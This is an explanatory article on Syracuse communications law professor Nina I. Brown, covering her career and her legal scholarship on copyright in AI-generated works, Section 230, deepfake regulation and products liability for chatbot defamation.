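# Nina I. Brown: media lawyer and communications law professor at Syracuse University

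## Who is Nina Brown, and how did she come to teach communications law?

Nina Iacono Brown, who signs her law review articles Nina I. Brown, teaches communications law at Syracuse University's S.I. Newhouse School of Public Communications in upstate New York. Communications law, also called media law, governs speech and media, and includes defamation, copyright, privacy and the First Amendment. Brown worked in advertising, then practised law, before becoming an academic.

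Most of her research is about how new technology affects these rules. She wrote about copyright in computer-generated works in 2018 and about deepfakes, realistic AI-made video, audio or images of events that never happened, in 2020. Both articles came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made such questions common. In 2023 she proposed using products liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, against companies whose chatbots defame people. No American court had yet ruled on chatbot defamation, which is probably the main reason to read her on AI.

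### From advertising to law

Brown majored in advertising at Newhouse and graduated in 2001. When she took communications law in her senior year, "something clicked", she said in a university profile, Rodoski's *Professors Honored with Prestigious Meredith and Teaching Recognition Awards* (2018). She said she already had the idea of returning to Newhouse one day to teach it.

Before law school, Brown went from copywriter at a small advertising agency to director of communications at a technology start-up, and then to associate vice president of brand development at a Fortune 500 company, according to her Newhouse School faculty biography, *Nina Iacono Brown*. She then attended Cornell Law School, where she concentrated on First Amendment and intellectual property law, and graduated in 2010. An American law degree normally takes three years, so she probably worked in business for about six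 years, from 2001 to 2007.

Brown then practised at the law firm Hancock & Estabrook and moved to Newhouse in 2015. She gave these dates in *Response to Request for Comments on Intellectual property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a letter answering the US Patent and Trademark Office's questions about AI and copyright.

The public record has the least detail about Brown's years in practice. Neither Brown in her letter nor the school in its biography names a client, a case or a court, and the school doesn't name the start-up or the Fortune 500 company either. The only clue is her remark in the letter that she had given a considerable part of her career, "as both a practicing attorney and professor", to copyright law, which fits the subject of her 2018 article. Neither that remark nor her later writing shows that she ever tried a defamation case.

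### At Newhouse

Newhouse trains journalists, advertisers and public relations people, so most of Brown's students are not future lawyers. She told Rodoski that this gives her "a bit of an uphill climb" each semester, because many seniors see a hard law course as one more thing between them and graduation. In 2018 she was teaching three communications law courses and Communications and Society (COM 107), the introductory course for every first-year Newhouse student. *Nina Brown*, a more recent short biography from the journalism institute RJI, mentions only communications law courses.

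She teaches with current examples and has students make things. In a course on advertising and public relations, she had students create print advertisements or press releases that, without their knowing it, were full of legal problems. The class spent the rest of the semester finding and fixing them. She won a teaching award for the idea in 2017 from the law division of the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication, the main US body for teachers in the field. In 2018 she was one of seven winners of Syracuse's Meredith Teaching Recognition Award, a $3,000 prize for teachers without tenure.

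Brown was still an assistant professor in October 2022, according to *Supreme Court Justices Pressured To Decide on the Constitutionality of Social Media* (2022), a university notice about her interview with Bloomberg Law. By April 2025 she was an associate professor, according to Syracuse University's *University to Honor Those Making a Difference at One University Awards* (2025), which also named her a Laura J. and L. Douglas Meredith Professor for Teaching Excellence for 2025 to 2028.

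The Meredith Professorship is a fixed-term honour held alongside an ordinary faculty post. Under the rules in Syracuse University's *Meredith Professorships*, only tenured faculty can hold it, so Brown had tenure by the time she received it. The university usually appoints two people a year. A dean nominates each candidate, a committee of faculty and students reviews the candidates, and the chancellor makes the final choice. Holders receive $20,000 a year in extra salary and $10,000 a year for professional development and teaching programmes. In return, they run events for other faculty on a teaching theme of their choice.

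The committee looks for excellent teaching and the ability to improve teaching elsewhere on campus. Candidates must also have a record of significant scholarly or creative work. The award is fairly rare at Brown's school, the Newhouse School, which counted the magazine teacher Melissa Chessher, who received it before Brown, as only its fourth recipient since the programme began in 1995.

### Her main articles

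Brown's academic writing has appeared in American law reviews. Law students edit most of these journals, though law professors edit the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, which published her chatbot article. The articles are legal arguments, built from statutes, court decisions and other scholarship, and not reports of experiments. The main ones are:

- *Fight Terror, Not Twitter* (2017), *Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review*, volume 37, on lawsuits that blame social networks for terrorist attacks.
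- *Artificial Authors* (2018), *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, volume 20, on copyright in computer-generated works.
- *Say This, Not That* (2018), with the media law scholar Jonathan Peters, *Syracuse Law Review*, volume 68, on government control of social media.
- *Deepfakes and the Weaponization of Disinformation* (2020), *Virginia Journal of Law & Technology*, volume 23, on whether existing law can deal with harmful deepfakes.
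- *Regulatory Goldilocks* (2021), *Texas A&M Law Review*, volume 8, on harmful content on social media.
- *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), *Journal of Free Speech Law*, volume 3, on products liability for chatbot defamation.

She has written for general readers too, including a *Slate* essay of June 2017 on whether social networks should be liable for terrorism.

The Newhouse School's notice *Brown law review articles accepted for publication* links both 2018 articles with the *Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal* because its editors chose them for the journal's fiftieth selected bibliography on computers, technology and the law, but Rutgers did not publish them. The same notice gives the Columbia and Syracuse citations, and *Jonathan Peters CV* (2026) also lists the co-written piece under the *Syracuse Law Review*. At least one online index lists the 2021 article with Brown's middle initial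 as "W."

### The law behind the articles

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. It applies to Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to states and cities, but not to private companies. A social network can therefore delete criticism of a governor without violating the amendment, even though a state that fined the critic would have a constitutional problem. In the Newhouse School's research profile *Nina Iacono Brown*, Brown said that social networks, as private companies, are free to regulate what their users say, and that their terms of service largely reserve that right.

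The Supreme Court later went further in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms' moderation of posts. On that view, a state that orders a platform to carry a post may be violating the platform's rights. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws could stand.

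Freedom of speech has exceptions, and defamation is the one that matters most for Brown's later work. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms someone's reputation. To win, a plaintiff in an American court generally has to show

- a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff,
- communication of that statement to at least one other person (lawyers call this "publication", even for a private email),
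- fault on the speaker's part, and
- harm, which the law presumes for some especially serious accusations.

Brown teaches defamation with an exercise in which students pair up, write a defamatory tweet about her, and argue over whether it meets the legal test. Suppose a student tweets that a professor sold exam answers. If the claim is false, the tweet meets the test, because it states something as fact, other people read it, and it would damage any teacher's reputation. There would be no case if the student had called the professor the most boring lecturer on campus, because that is an opinion and can't be proved false. The accusation about exam answers wouldn't be defamatory either if the student had sent it only to the professor.

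The remaining element is fault, the blameworthy state of mind or carelessness that a defamation plaintiff must prove. How much fault depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove actual malice, and it soon extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. Recklessness requires more than carelessness, because the speaker must have had serious doubts about the truth and gone ahead anyway. The Court reasoned that people who fear ruinous damages for honest mistakes will stop criticising the powerful.

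Private people can prove defamation more easily. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let each state set its own standard for them, so long as it required some fault, and most states chose negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If the professor counts as a private person, it may be enough to show that the student repeated a rumour that any sensible person would have checked. A celebrity professor would instead have to show that the student made the story up or seriously doubted it. Under both standards, the court examines the conduct or state of mind of whoever was responsible for the words.

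The professor might prefer to sue the platform, which has more money than the student. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents this, because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter can be liable for it as a publisher, but a website that hosts the same letter as a comment usually can't be. Since the federal appeals decision in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have mostly applied this rule even where the service knew about the complaint and left the post up. The student remains liable for the tweet. Section 230 also covers decisions to take material down. *Misguided Federalism* (Alex Chemerinsky and Erwin Chemerinsky, 2023) describes it as immunity for user content that platforms "host or remove", and argues that it overrides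 almost all of the state social media regulations that the First Amendment would allow.

Brown's earliest research at Newhouse examined how far this protection extends. In 2016 the widow of a government contractor who died in a terrorist attack abroad sued Twitter under federal laws against supporting terrorism. Her lawyers tried to get around Section 230 by basing the claim on Twitter's decision to let terrorists use the service to organise, recruit and raise funds, rather than on any particular post. Six more suits against social networks followed while Brown was working on the subject. According to the Newhouse School, she concluded that Section 230 should still bar such claims, because deciding who may use a platform is much like deciding what to publish on it. But she thought a network that earned advertising money from terrorist content might lose its immunity. Even then, the plaintiffs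 would only have avoided an early dismissal, not won the case.

Her main conclusion has held up reasonably well. A federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). The Supreme Court took up the issue in 2023 but did not settle it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it found that the plaintiffs had no valid claim under the anti-terrorism law, so it did not need to interpret Section 230.

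The statute has undisputed limits. It gives no defence against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, so a copyright owner can still sue a website. It also covers only information from someone else, so a company that writes a defamatory sentence, or helps to create or develop one, can be held liable for it like any other speaker.

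## What did she argue about AI authorship, social media and deepfakes?

In *Artificial Authors*, Brown argued that a work should be eligible for copyright even if a computer produced it and no human contributed any of the expression. She repeated the argument in a December 2019 letter to the US Patent and Trademark Office, attaching the article. American courts and the Copyright Office have since taken the opposite position, but her main proposal was for Congress to change the statute, which it could still do.

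### The case for copyright in computer-generated works

Brown used "computer-generated work" to mean a work whose specific content the programmer hasn't decided in advance. Text typed into a word processor doesn't count, because the user dictates it. Her main example was the Next Rembrandt, a portrait in Rembrandt's style from the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson. The programmers chose the style but not the final image. The team studied almost 350 paintings and gave an algorithm data from 168,263 painting fragments. The algorithm generated a new face, and the team 3D-printed the picture with the texture of real paint.

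Brown based her argument on the purpose of copyright. American law gives authors exclusive rights so that they will produce more books, songs and pictures for the public. Brown set aside some scholars' theory that copyright is an author's natural right, because Congress and the courts had rejected it. She reasoned that if the goal is more creative work, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine produces it.

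She then went through the legal requirements, starting with fixation, which means that a work must exist in some lasting form. A computer's painting on a canvas or hard drive meets this as easily as a human's. The work must also be original, meaning that its maker didn't copy it and that it has at least a little creativity. Brown answered the objection that neural networks can't create anything independently because they learn from existing works by arguing that artists learn this way too. Renaissance apprentices copied their masters, and Manet took inspiration for *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* from an Italian print. The law treats a human's imitation as infringement if it is too close to the original, and she would apply the same rule to machines.

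Her letter made a similar comparison when the patent office asked about AI that learns from copyrighted material. Brown thought existing law could handle this through fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors, including harm to the market for the original, and in her view none of them depends on whether the new work's creator is human. Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of the market factor in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). He ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but wrote that AI trained on books could flood the market with competing ones, which no human reader could do.

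The last requirement is an author, which Brown called the biggest obstacle. The Constitution and the Copyright Act both refer to authors or authorship, but neither defines an author as human. The Copyright Office, however, required a human author, and its manual gave examples of works it would not register, such as a monkey's photograph, an elephant's mural and a song credited to the Holy Spirit. Brown accepted these exclusions, since copyright won't encourage an elephant to paint more. But she thought the manual's machine-made examples, such as X-ray images and a song moved to a different key, had little bearing on software that makes choices of its own, because they came from rote processes.

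Her best legal evidence was the rule on works made for hire. When a newspaper's employee writes a story, the newspaper is legally the author, even though it is usually a corporation. Brown called this "a reasonable basis to argue that authors need not be human". She also cited *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), in which a federal appeals court upheld copyright in a book that both sides attributed to celestial beings. That case supports her argument less than it first seems to, because the court attributed authorship to the people who had put the revelations into writing.

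Brown wrote in her 2018 article that "author" should "perhaps" include computers, and she dropped the "perhaps" in her 2019 letter.

### Who would own the work?

Brown did not want the computer to own anything, since the law treats computers as property. The software developer has a better claim, having designed the process that makes the work. But the developer already owns the copyright in the code, and she thought a second copyright in the output would be "two bites at the apple". The customer also usually runs the program and so fixes the work in tangible form. Joint ownership fails too, because co-authors must each contribute something copyrightable and intend to be co-authors, and a software company often doesn't know who its customers are.

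That left the end user, such as the Associated Press, which since 2014 has used software to write stories about company earnings. Brown argued that if the agency owned those stories, the software would be worth more to it and the developer could charge more.

Brown acknowledged that courts look for the person with creative control, and that a user who merely starts a program has very little. She concluded that under existing law neither the developer nor the user normally qualifies as the author, so nobody owns the work and anyone may copy it. She therefore asked Congress to add a "legal fiction" to the Copyright Act's section on ownership, making the end user the author. The Act already treats employers as authors of works they didn't write. Britain has had a comparable rule since 1988, under which the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary to create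 it.

Brown answered the usual objection, that computers don't need encouragement, by saying that the people who write and run the programs do. That is true, but they may already have enough. The Associated Press adopted its software, and *The Washington Post* published more than 850 automated stories in 2017, while the Copyright Office was refusing to recognise machine authors. Brown pointed out that newspapers also rely on advertising and still get copyright in their articles. This shows that having another source of income doesn't disqualify an author, but not that copyright would lead to more AI-made works, as her incentive argument requires.

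She also warned that without copyright protection, innovators might lose interest in creative AI, or that innovation would move to countries that offered it. So far this looks wrong, since generative AI has grown enormously in the United States since 2022 with the human-author rule in force throughout. Some uses, such as fully automated music, might have attracted even more money with copyright, but the industry has not lacked investment.

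In *Artificial Creativity* (2020), Megan Svedman argued against any copyright in such works. She examined a Rutgers University system that studies existing art and generates pictures that are new but not too unfamiliar. The coders wrote the starting program but don't control how the system learns, so she thought their causal link to any particular picture was too weak to make them its authors. Brown also rejected the coders' claim, but for different reasons. Svedman's reasoning is still a problem for Brown's proposal, because a user who only presses a button controls even less of the process.

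### The courts and the Copyright Office

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author, and the Copyright Office had refused. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion for the court relied on parts of the statute that only make sense for people, such as a copyright term based on the author's lifetime and rights that pass to a widow or children.

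Brown had already criticised this kind of reasoning in 2018, after another appeals court used the same family words against a macaque in the "monkey selfie" case, *Naruto v. Slater*. She replied that corporations hold copyrights without having widows or children either. The court in *Thaler* read the work-for-hire rule as a way of passing on authorship that starts with a human, such as the reporter who wrote the newspaper's story. The Creativity Machine had no authorship to pass on to Thaler, according to JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*. This is a convincing reply to Brown's reading of the existing statute, but it doesn't affect her proposal to amend it.

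The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). It could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The appeals court also did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author because he had built and used the machine, a question closer to Brown's proposal. He had not raised that argument with the Copyright Office in time. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect because applicants can name the person who created, operated or used the AI as the author.

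That prediction is probably too optimistic for applicants. In a January 2025 report on AI and copyright, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to be authors of the output. It also saw no good case for the kind of new statutory right Brown wanted. In 2023 it had refused to register Jason Allen's prize-winning AI image as he submitted it, even though he said he had entered at least 624 prompts. People can still own what they add themselves, such as text they write around AI images or their arrangement of the images. Brown went much further in her letter, arguing that designing the algorithm, choosing its training data or just running it should each be enough.

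### Government control of social media

On copyright, Brown wanted Congress to act. On false speech online, she mostly wanted it to hold back.

In 2020 Brown drew on *Say This, Not That*, her 2018 article with Jonathan Peters, to argue that a law making platforms find and remove content because it is false would probably violate the companies' own First Amendment rights. On this view, such a law would conflict with both the user's right to say many false things and the platform's separate right to decide what it carries. *Moody v. NetChoice* later strongly supported the platform's right. The states in that case wanted posts kept up, but an order to take lawful posts down overrides the company's choice in the same way.

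### What worried her about deepfakes

Brown made the claim about forced removal part of her argument in *Deepfakes and the Weaponization of Disinformation*. She opened the article with a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The actor Jordan Peele had made it as a warning. At the time, people had mostly used the technology to put women's faces into pornography without their consent, and Brown knew of no other confirmed unlawful use. She expected blackmail, false announcements of attacks, and fake videos of candidates released just before an election.

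A blackmailer only has to show a fake video to the victim, but a video meant to swing an election needs a mass audience, which social media can supply within hours. Brown's example was a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, edited to make her sound drunk. The editing was simple and used no AI, yet the video had 2.5 million views within a day. YouTube took it down, while Facebook left it up because falsity alone didn't break its rules.

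Brown thought the greatest danger was that people would stop trusting real video. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. She asked readers to imagine the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump made lewd remarks about women, coming out after deepfakes had become convincing. His supporters would have dismissed it, his opponents would have believed it, and everyone else would have been unsure. Removing fakes and punishing their makers does little to solve this problem, because the disputed recording is real.

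She doubted that detection software would solve the problem of deepfakes. Researchers had found useful clues, such as people in deepfakes blinking too rarely, but forgers could fix each flaw once it was published. Even a perfect detector would work only if people trusted it. If the Pentagon announced that a damaging video of the president was fake, many viewers would suspect a cover-up. The software also wouldn't help against a fake that a blackmailer sends privately.

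For public videos, platforms would have to scan files at upload and decide which deepfakes to allow. The same technology produces satire, better film dubbing and synthetic voices for people who have lost their own, so scanning software can't distinguish harmful fakes from harmless ones. Human reviewers might be able to, but YouTube users were uploading 300 hours of video a minute, too much for people to review.

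### Why she opposed a ban

Brown argued that a general ban on false videos would fail in court because the First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to remove protection from speech just because it is false. The government can more easily restrict lies that cause a specific legal harm, such as fraud or defamation. But Brown saw a weakness in the traditional theory that truth wins in open debate, because platforms' algorithms can spread a shocking fake faster than the correction.

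She found that existing law already covered much of the harm:

- Criminal laws on extortion, cyberstalking, fraud and, in some states, impersonation could apply to the worst uses.
- Victims could sue for defamation or emotional distress, and in some states for "false light", a privacy claim against offensive and misleading portrayals.
- A person whose face appeared in a fake advertisement could claim a violation of the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of someone's identity.

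Copyright would rarely help, she thought, because a deepfake assembled from many photographs is probably fair use.

Deepfake makers are hard to catch. The Reddit user who first released deepfake code was anonymous, and so was the one who turned it into an app. Other makers live abroad, out of reach of American courts. Even a victim who finds the maker may spend years in court, reliving the episode, and win damages that the maker can't pay.

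A 2024 case shows how Brown's patchwork of older laws can apply when a deepfake's maker is known. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. Federal regulators fined him $6 million under rules against disguising a caller's number, not for the fake voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

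Suing the platform would solve the problem of finding a defendant, but Section 230 generally makes platforms immune from such suits. Brown noted that Congress narrowed that immunity in 2018 to allow some sex-trafficking claims, and might narrow it again for deepfakes. She thought doing so would help victims collect damages but could fundamentally change online video sharing.

### The bills and what happened in court

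Brown found fault with most of the deepfake laws and bills of the time. A 2018 bill from Senator Ben Sasse would have made it a federal felony to create a deepfake for distribution with the aim of helping someone break the law. The law professor Orin Kerr had pointed out that such conduct was already criminal. Distributors would have been liable only if they actually knew that a video was a deepfake, and Brown asked whether one user's complaint would be enough to give a platform that knowledge. She feared that a platform with good detection software would block every deepfake, including satire. A 2019 House bill required watermarks on deepfakes, a rule that people making malicious ones would ignore.

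In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video in order to influence an election. Brown predicted that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and a narrowly drawn rule. She also expected First Amendment challenges to a similar California law, even though it exempted satire.

Court rulings on later California laws support her general view. In 2024 the state passed one law against distributing deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. The social network X sued, as did Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that the law on distribution violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 barred the law on platforms. The first ruling fits the free speech objections Brown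 had made to the 2019 laws. She had discussed Section 230 as a defence against lawsuits by injured people, but not as a limit on state regulation. Results elsewhere are less clear. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block that state's election deepfake law, citing problems with the plaintiffs' standing and timing, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

### Her recommendations and the Take It Down Act

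Brown advised legislators to wait, see where existing law failed, and fill those gaps with narrow laws. In the meantime, she wanted platforms to voluntarily help pay for detection research, take down reported videos while a person reviews them, check uploads from new accounts more closely, and label fakes clearly.

This is the weakest part of the article. Brown wrote earlier in it that it "may be unrealistic" to expect platforms to check content this way, given the cost and the volume of uploads. She answered that they would act to win back public trust and avoid regulation. That pressure has not been reliable, as Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States.

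Her advice on filling gaps in the law has held up better. Brown noticed that most state laws against revenge pornography covered only real images, so a victim of a fake might have no case. She recommended extending those laws to cover fakes. She also thought a 2019 California law that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue had a good chance of surviving a legal challenge because it was narrow. Congress took a similar approach in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. An offence involving an adult carries up to two years in prison.

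The Act also regulates the removal of these images, which Brown had hoped to leave to the companies. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. A victim can therefore have an image removed even if its maker is anonymous or abroad. But Brown had warned that people misuse takedown systems to remove things they merely dislike. The Act gives platforms little reason to refuse such requests, because they risk a penalty for missing the deadline but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

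## How would she hold companies responsible for chatbot defamation?

In *Bots Behaving Badly*, Brown proposed judging an AI company by how it designed its chatbot, much as courts judge the makers of cars and ladders. Victims could bring a separate products liability claim instead of suing for defamation, or they could sue for defamation and the court could use products liability as a test of fault. The fault test is less bold than the separate claim, but courts are more likely to accept it because it keeps the protections for speech that the Supreme Court has built into defamation law.

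### A speaker without a state of mind

The introduction to *Bots Behaving Badly* mentions earlier cases of machines producing harmful words that no human chose. Google's autocomplete led to lawsuits by suggesting words such as "rapist" and "fraud", and Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages within hours of its launch. Brown expected people harmed by a chatbot to think first of suing for defamation, but then to struggle to meet its requirement of fault.

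Brown wrote that chatbots "cannot act carelessly or recklessly", in a passage that Calvert quotes in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025). They are algorithms without mental states. She argued that their developers will almost never have the state of mind that defamation requires either. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia over a false ChatGPT answer, OpenAI similarly argued that none of its employees had known about the answer before the user saw it.

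This problem is much worse for public figures. They must prove actual malice, and usually nobody at the company has seen the statement. Private people need to prove only negligence, and a company can be careless in how it builds or tests a system. In *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tenzer argues that AI does little to disrupt proof of defamation, partly because people and companies create and curate these systems. That is a fair reply to the idea that private plaintiffs need a new kind of claim. But courts still have to decide what careful chatbot design looks like, and defamation cases about reporters and editors offer little help.

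### What counts as a defective design

Products liability distinguishes a mistake in making one item from a flaw in the design they all share. A loose wire in one toaster is a manufacturing defect, while overheating in every toaster of that type is a design defect. Chatbot errors fit the design category better because all users of a given version get answers from the same underlying model.

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Some ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many others require a reasonable alternative design, which is a feasible design that would have reduced the harm. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted the alternative-design test in its 1998 *Restatement* on products liability. This test considers the safer design's drawbacks as well as the risks it would reduce. For example,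 a car that can't go faster than 20 miles an hour would be safer, but few people would consider it a reasonable alternative to an ordinary car.

Brown wrote that a chatbot could be defective if its design made it "likely to generate defamatory statements". The law professor Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell in *Risky Speech Systems* (2024), picked out four of her examples:

- training the model on datasets full of false content,
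- putting sensational content ahead of accuracy,
- taking no steps to make hallucinations less likely, and
- failing to test the system.

Hallucinations are false statements that an AI model presents as fact.

These examples are useful because they concern decisions that people made before anyone asked the chatbot a question. A plaintiff can look for evidence of those decisions in company records and question engineers about them. Two of the examples, though, wouldn't be enough on their own to win a case. Almost any large collection of internet text contains falsehoods, so the plaintiff would have to show that the company could have used better data or filtered out the worst of it. A failure to test doesn't by itself make a product defective, but it matters if testing would have revealed a problem that the company could have fixed.

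Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, describe several techniques that could serve as alternative designs. A chatbot can retrieve documents and answer from them instead of relying only on patterns from its training. Developers can also train it further using people's ratings of its answers, or train it to decline some questions. Each technique has a drawback. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about living people will defame almost nobody, but it also won't tell users who their senator is.

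### The accountant's case

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether a local accountant is trustworthy. The chatbot answers that he pleaded guilty to fraud in 2019. The accountant has never faced any charge, but the shop owner believes the answer and hires someone else.

Most of the accountant's case is simple under ordinary defamation law. The chatbot produced a false statement of fact about him, another person read it, and he lost a client. Section 230 probably doesn't protect the company, because its own software composed the sentence, though courts haven't settled this. The company would also point to its warnings that answers may be wrong.

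Fault would be hard to prove, even under the negligence standard. If a newspaper had printed the sentence, he could ask why the reporter didn't check the court records. Here there was no reporter, and no employee saw the sentence. He could argue that it was careless to release a chatbot that was known to make things up, but by that reasoning it was careless to release any chatbot now on the market.

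Brown's fault test gives the accountant something more specific to prove. Suppose the company's records show that it never tested the chatbot on questions about real people, while competitors already had their chatbots search for sources before answering such questions and decline if they found none. Suppose also that the accountant's expert adds that feature and runs the shop owner's question many times, and the answers no longer mention a fraud conviction. This would be good evidence that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm. If the company already had the feature and had tested it well, but the chatbot still made one error, the accountant would probably lose, even though he had suffered just as much.

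He would use the same evidence about the design in a separate products liability claim. He would not have to prove fault as defamation law defines it, but he would have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that products liability covers damage to a reputation. The separate claim would gain him little, because evidence of a bad design would usually show negligence anyway. A senator in his position would gain far more, since a separate claim might avoid the need to prove actual malice.

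### Is a chatbot a product?

Brown concluded that a chatbot is a product, although the law has usually treated products as physical things and courts have generally refused to extend the category to ideas and words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court in California refused to apply products liability to the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia after two people relied on it and became critically ill. But the court suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its makers had designed it to do.

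A ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* gave Brown's conclusion some support. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbots playing characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's products liability claims, ruling that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, no way to report problems, and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms.

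That ruling gives Brown limited support because the accountant's complaint is about the words themselves. Age checks or a chatbot that seemed less human would not have helped him, since the harm came from a false sentence that the shop owner believed. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* identifies the same difficulty in suits against social media companies, where the alleged defect may be inseparable from the information communicated. Brown could answer that the defect is the missing source check and that the false sentence is only its result. A court might accept that argument, but Conway's ruling did not go that far.

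The case won't resolve the issue because Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in principle to settle it along with several similar suits, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or seek to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That leaves an early ruling by one trial judge, who assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The theory was still mostly untested in defamation cases in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) treated false AI output as a product defect that future plaintiffs might allege.

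The other hurdle is the economic loss doctrine, which generally prevents people from using products liability to recover purely financial losses. If a factory's new machine breaks down and injures nobody, the factory normally has to rely on its contract with the seller, not products liability, to recover its lost profits. The accountant's lost fees also look like a purely financial loss.

Brown thought the doctrine was not a problem for her proposal, and there are good reasons to agree with her. The accountant has no contract with the AI company, so he couldn't have bargained for protection. Defamation law has also long treated reputation as more than income, and allows damages for humiliation and loss of standing. But products liability grew up around injuries to people and their property, and a judge could easily decide that reputation belongs to defamation law alone. Kaminski wrote that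 readers may find this part of the article "more or less convincing".

Neither hurdle matters much if the accountant sues for defamation and the court uses Brown's idea only as a test of fault. He doesn't need to prove that the chatbot is legally a product, because the court is borrowing a way to judge its design. Defamation law already lets him recover for damage to his reputation.

### Can products liability get around the First Amendment?

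Kaminski liked the article but was not sure its approach would survive *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a Supreme Court case about threats. Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman over messages he sent to a singer, without having to prove that he understood how threatening they were. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness. It wanted to leave a margin of safety around lawful speech, so that people wouldn't keep quiet for fear of accidentally breaking the law.

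Kaminski described Brown's approach as "a sort of hack" to get around actual malice, and regretted that Brown had not really examined whether the Court would allow it. But Kaminski thought *Counterman* left room to move away from specific intent.

Her doubt is a weak objection to the fault test when the plaintiff is a private person. *Counterman* left the negligence standard from *Gertz* in place, and a court can decide whether a company was negligent by asking whether it designed its chatbot reasonably. But the test can't lower the standard for a senator, because even a very careless design falls short of actual malice.

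The separate products liability claim has a bigger problem under the First Amendment. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* notes that *New York Times v. Sullivan* applies constitutional limits to civil liability for speech in general, and objects that products liability does not require fault. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court would not let the preacher Jerry Falwell avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a parody for emotional distress instead of defamation. Courts would probably also apply that rule to a senator who sued for products liability over a chatbot's false statement.

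Private plaintiffs could also have trouble, because *Gertz* requires some fault, and a state that judges designs only by what consumers expect might find a product defective even though its maker took reasonable care. The reasonable-alternative-design test is more likely to meet that requirement because it is close to negligence.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it is. If courts decide that it isn't, Brown's separate claim will be much easier to defend.

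### New York University's version

In December 2024, New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic filed a brief supporting neither side in *Walters v. OpenAI*. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) cited Brown's article for the idea that courts could assess fault by using design-defect law to judge what an AI company did before releasing a model.

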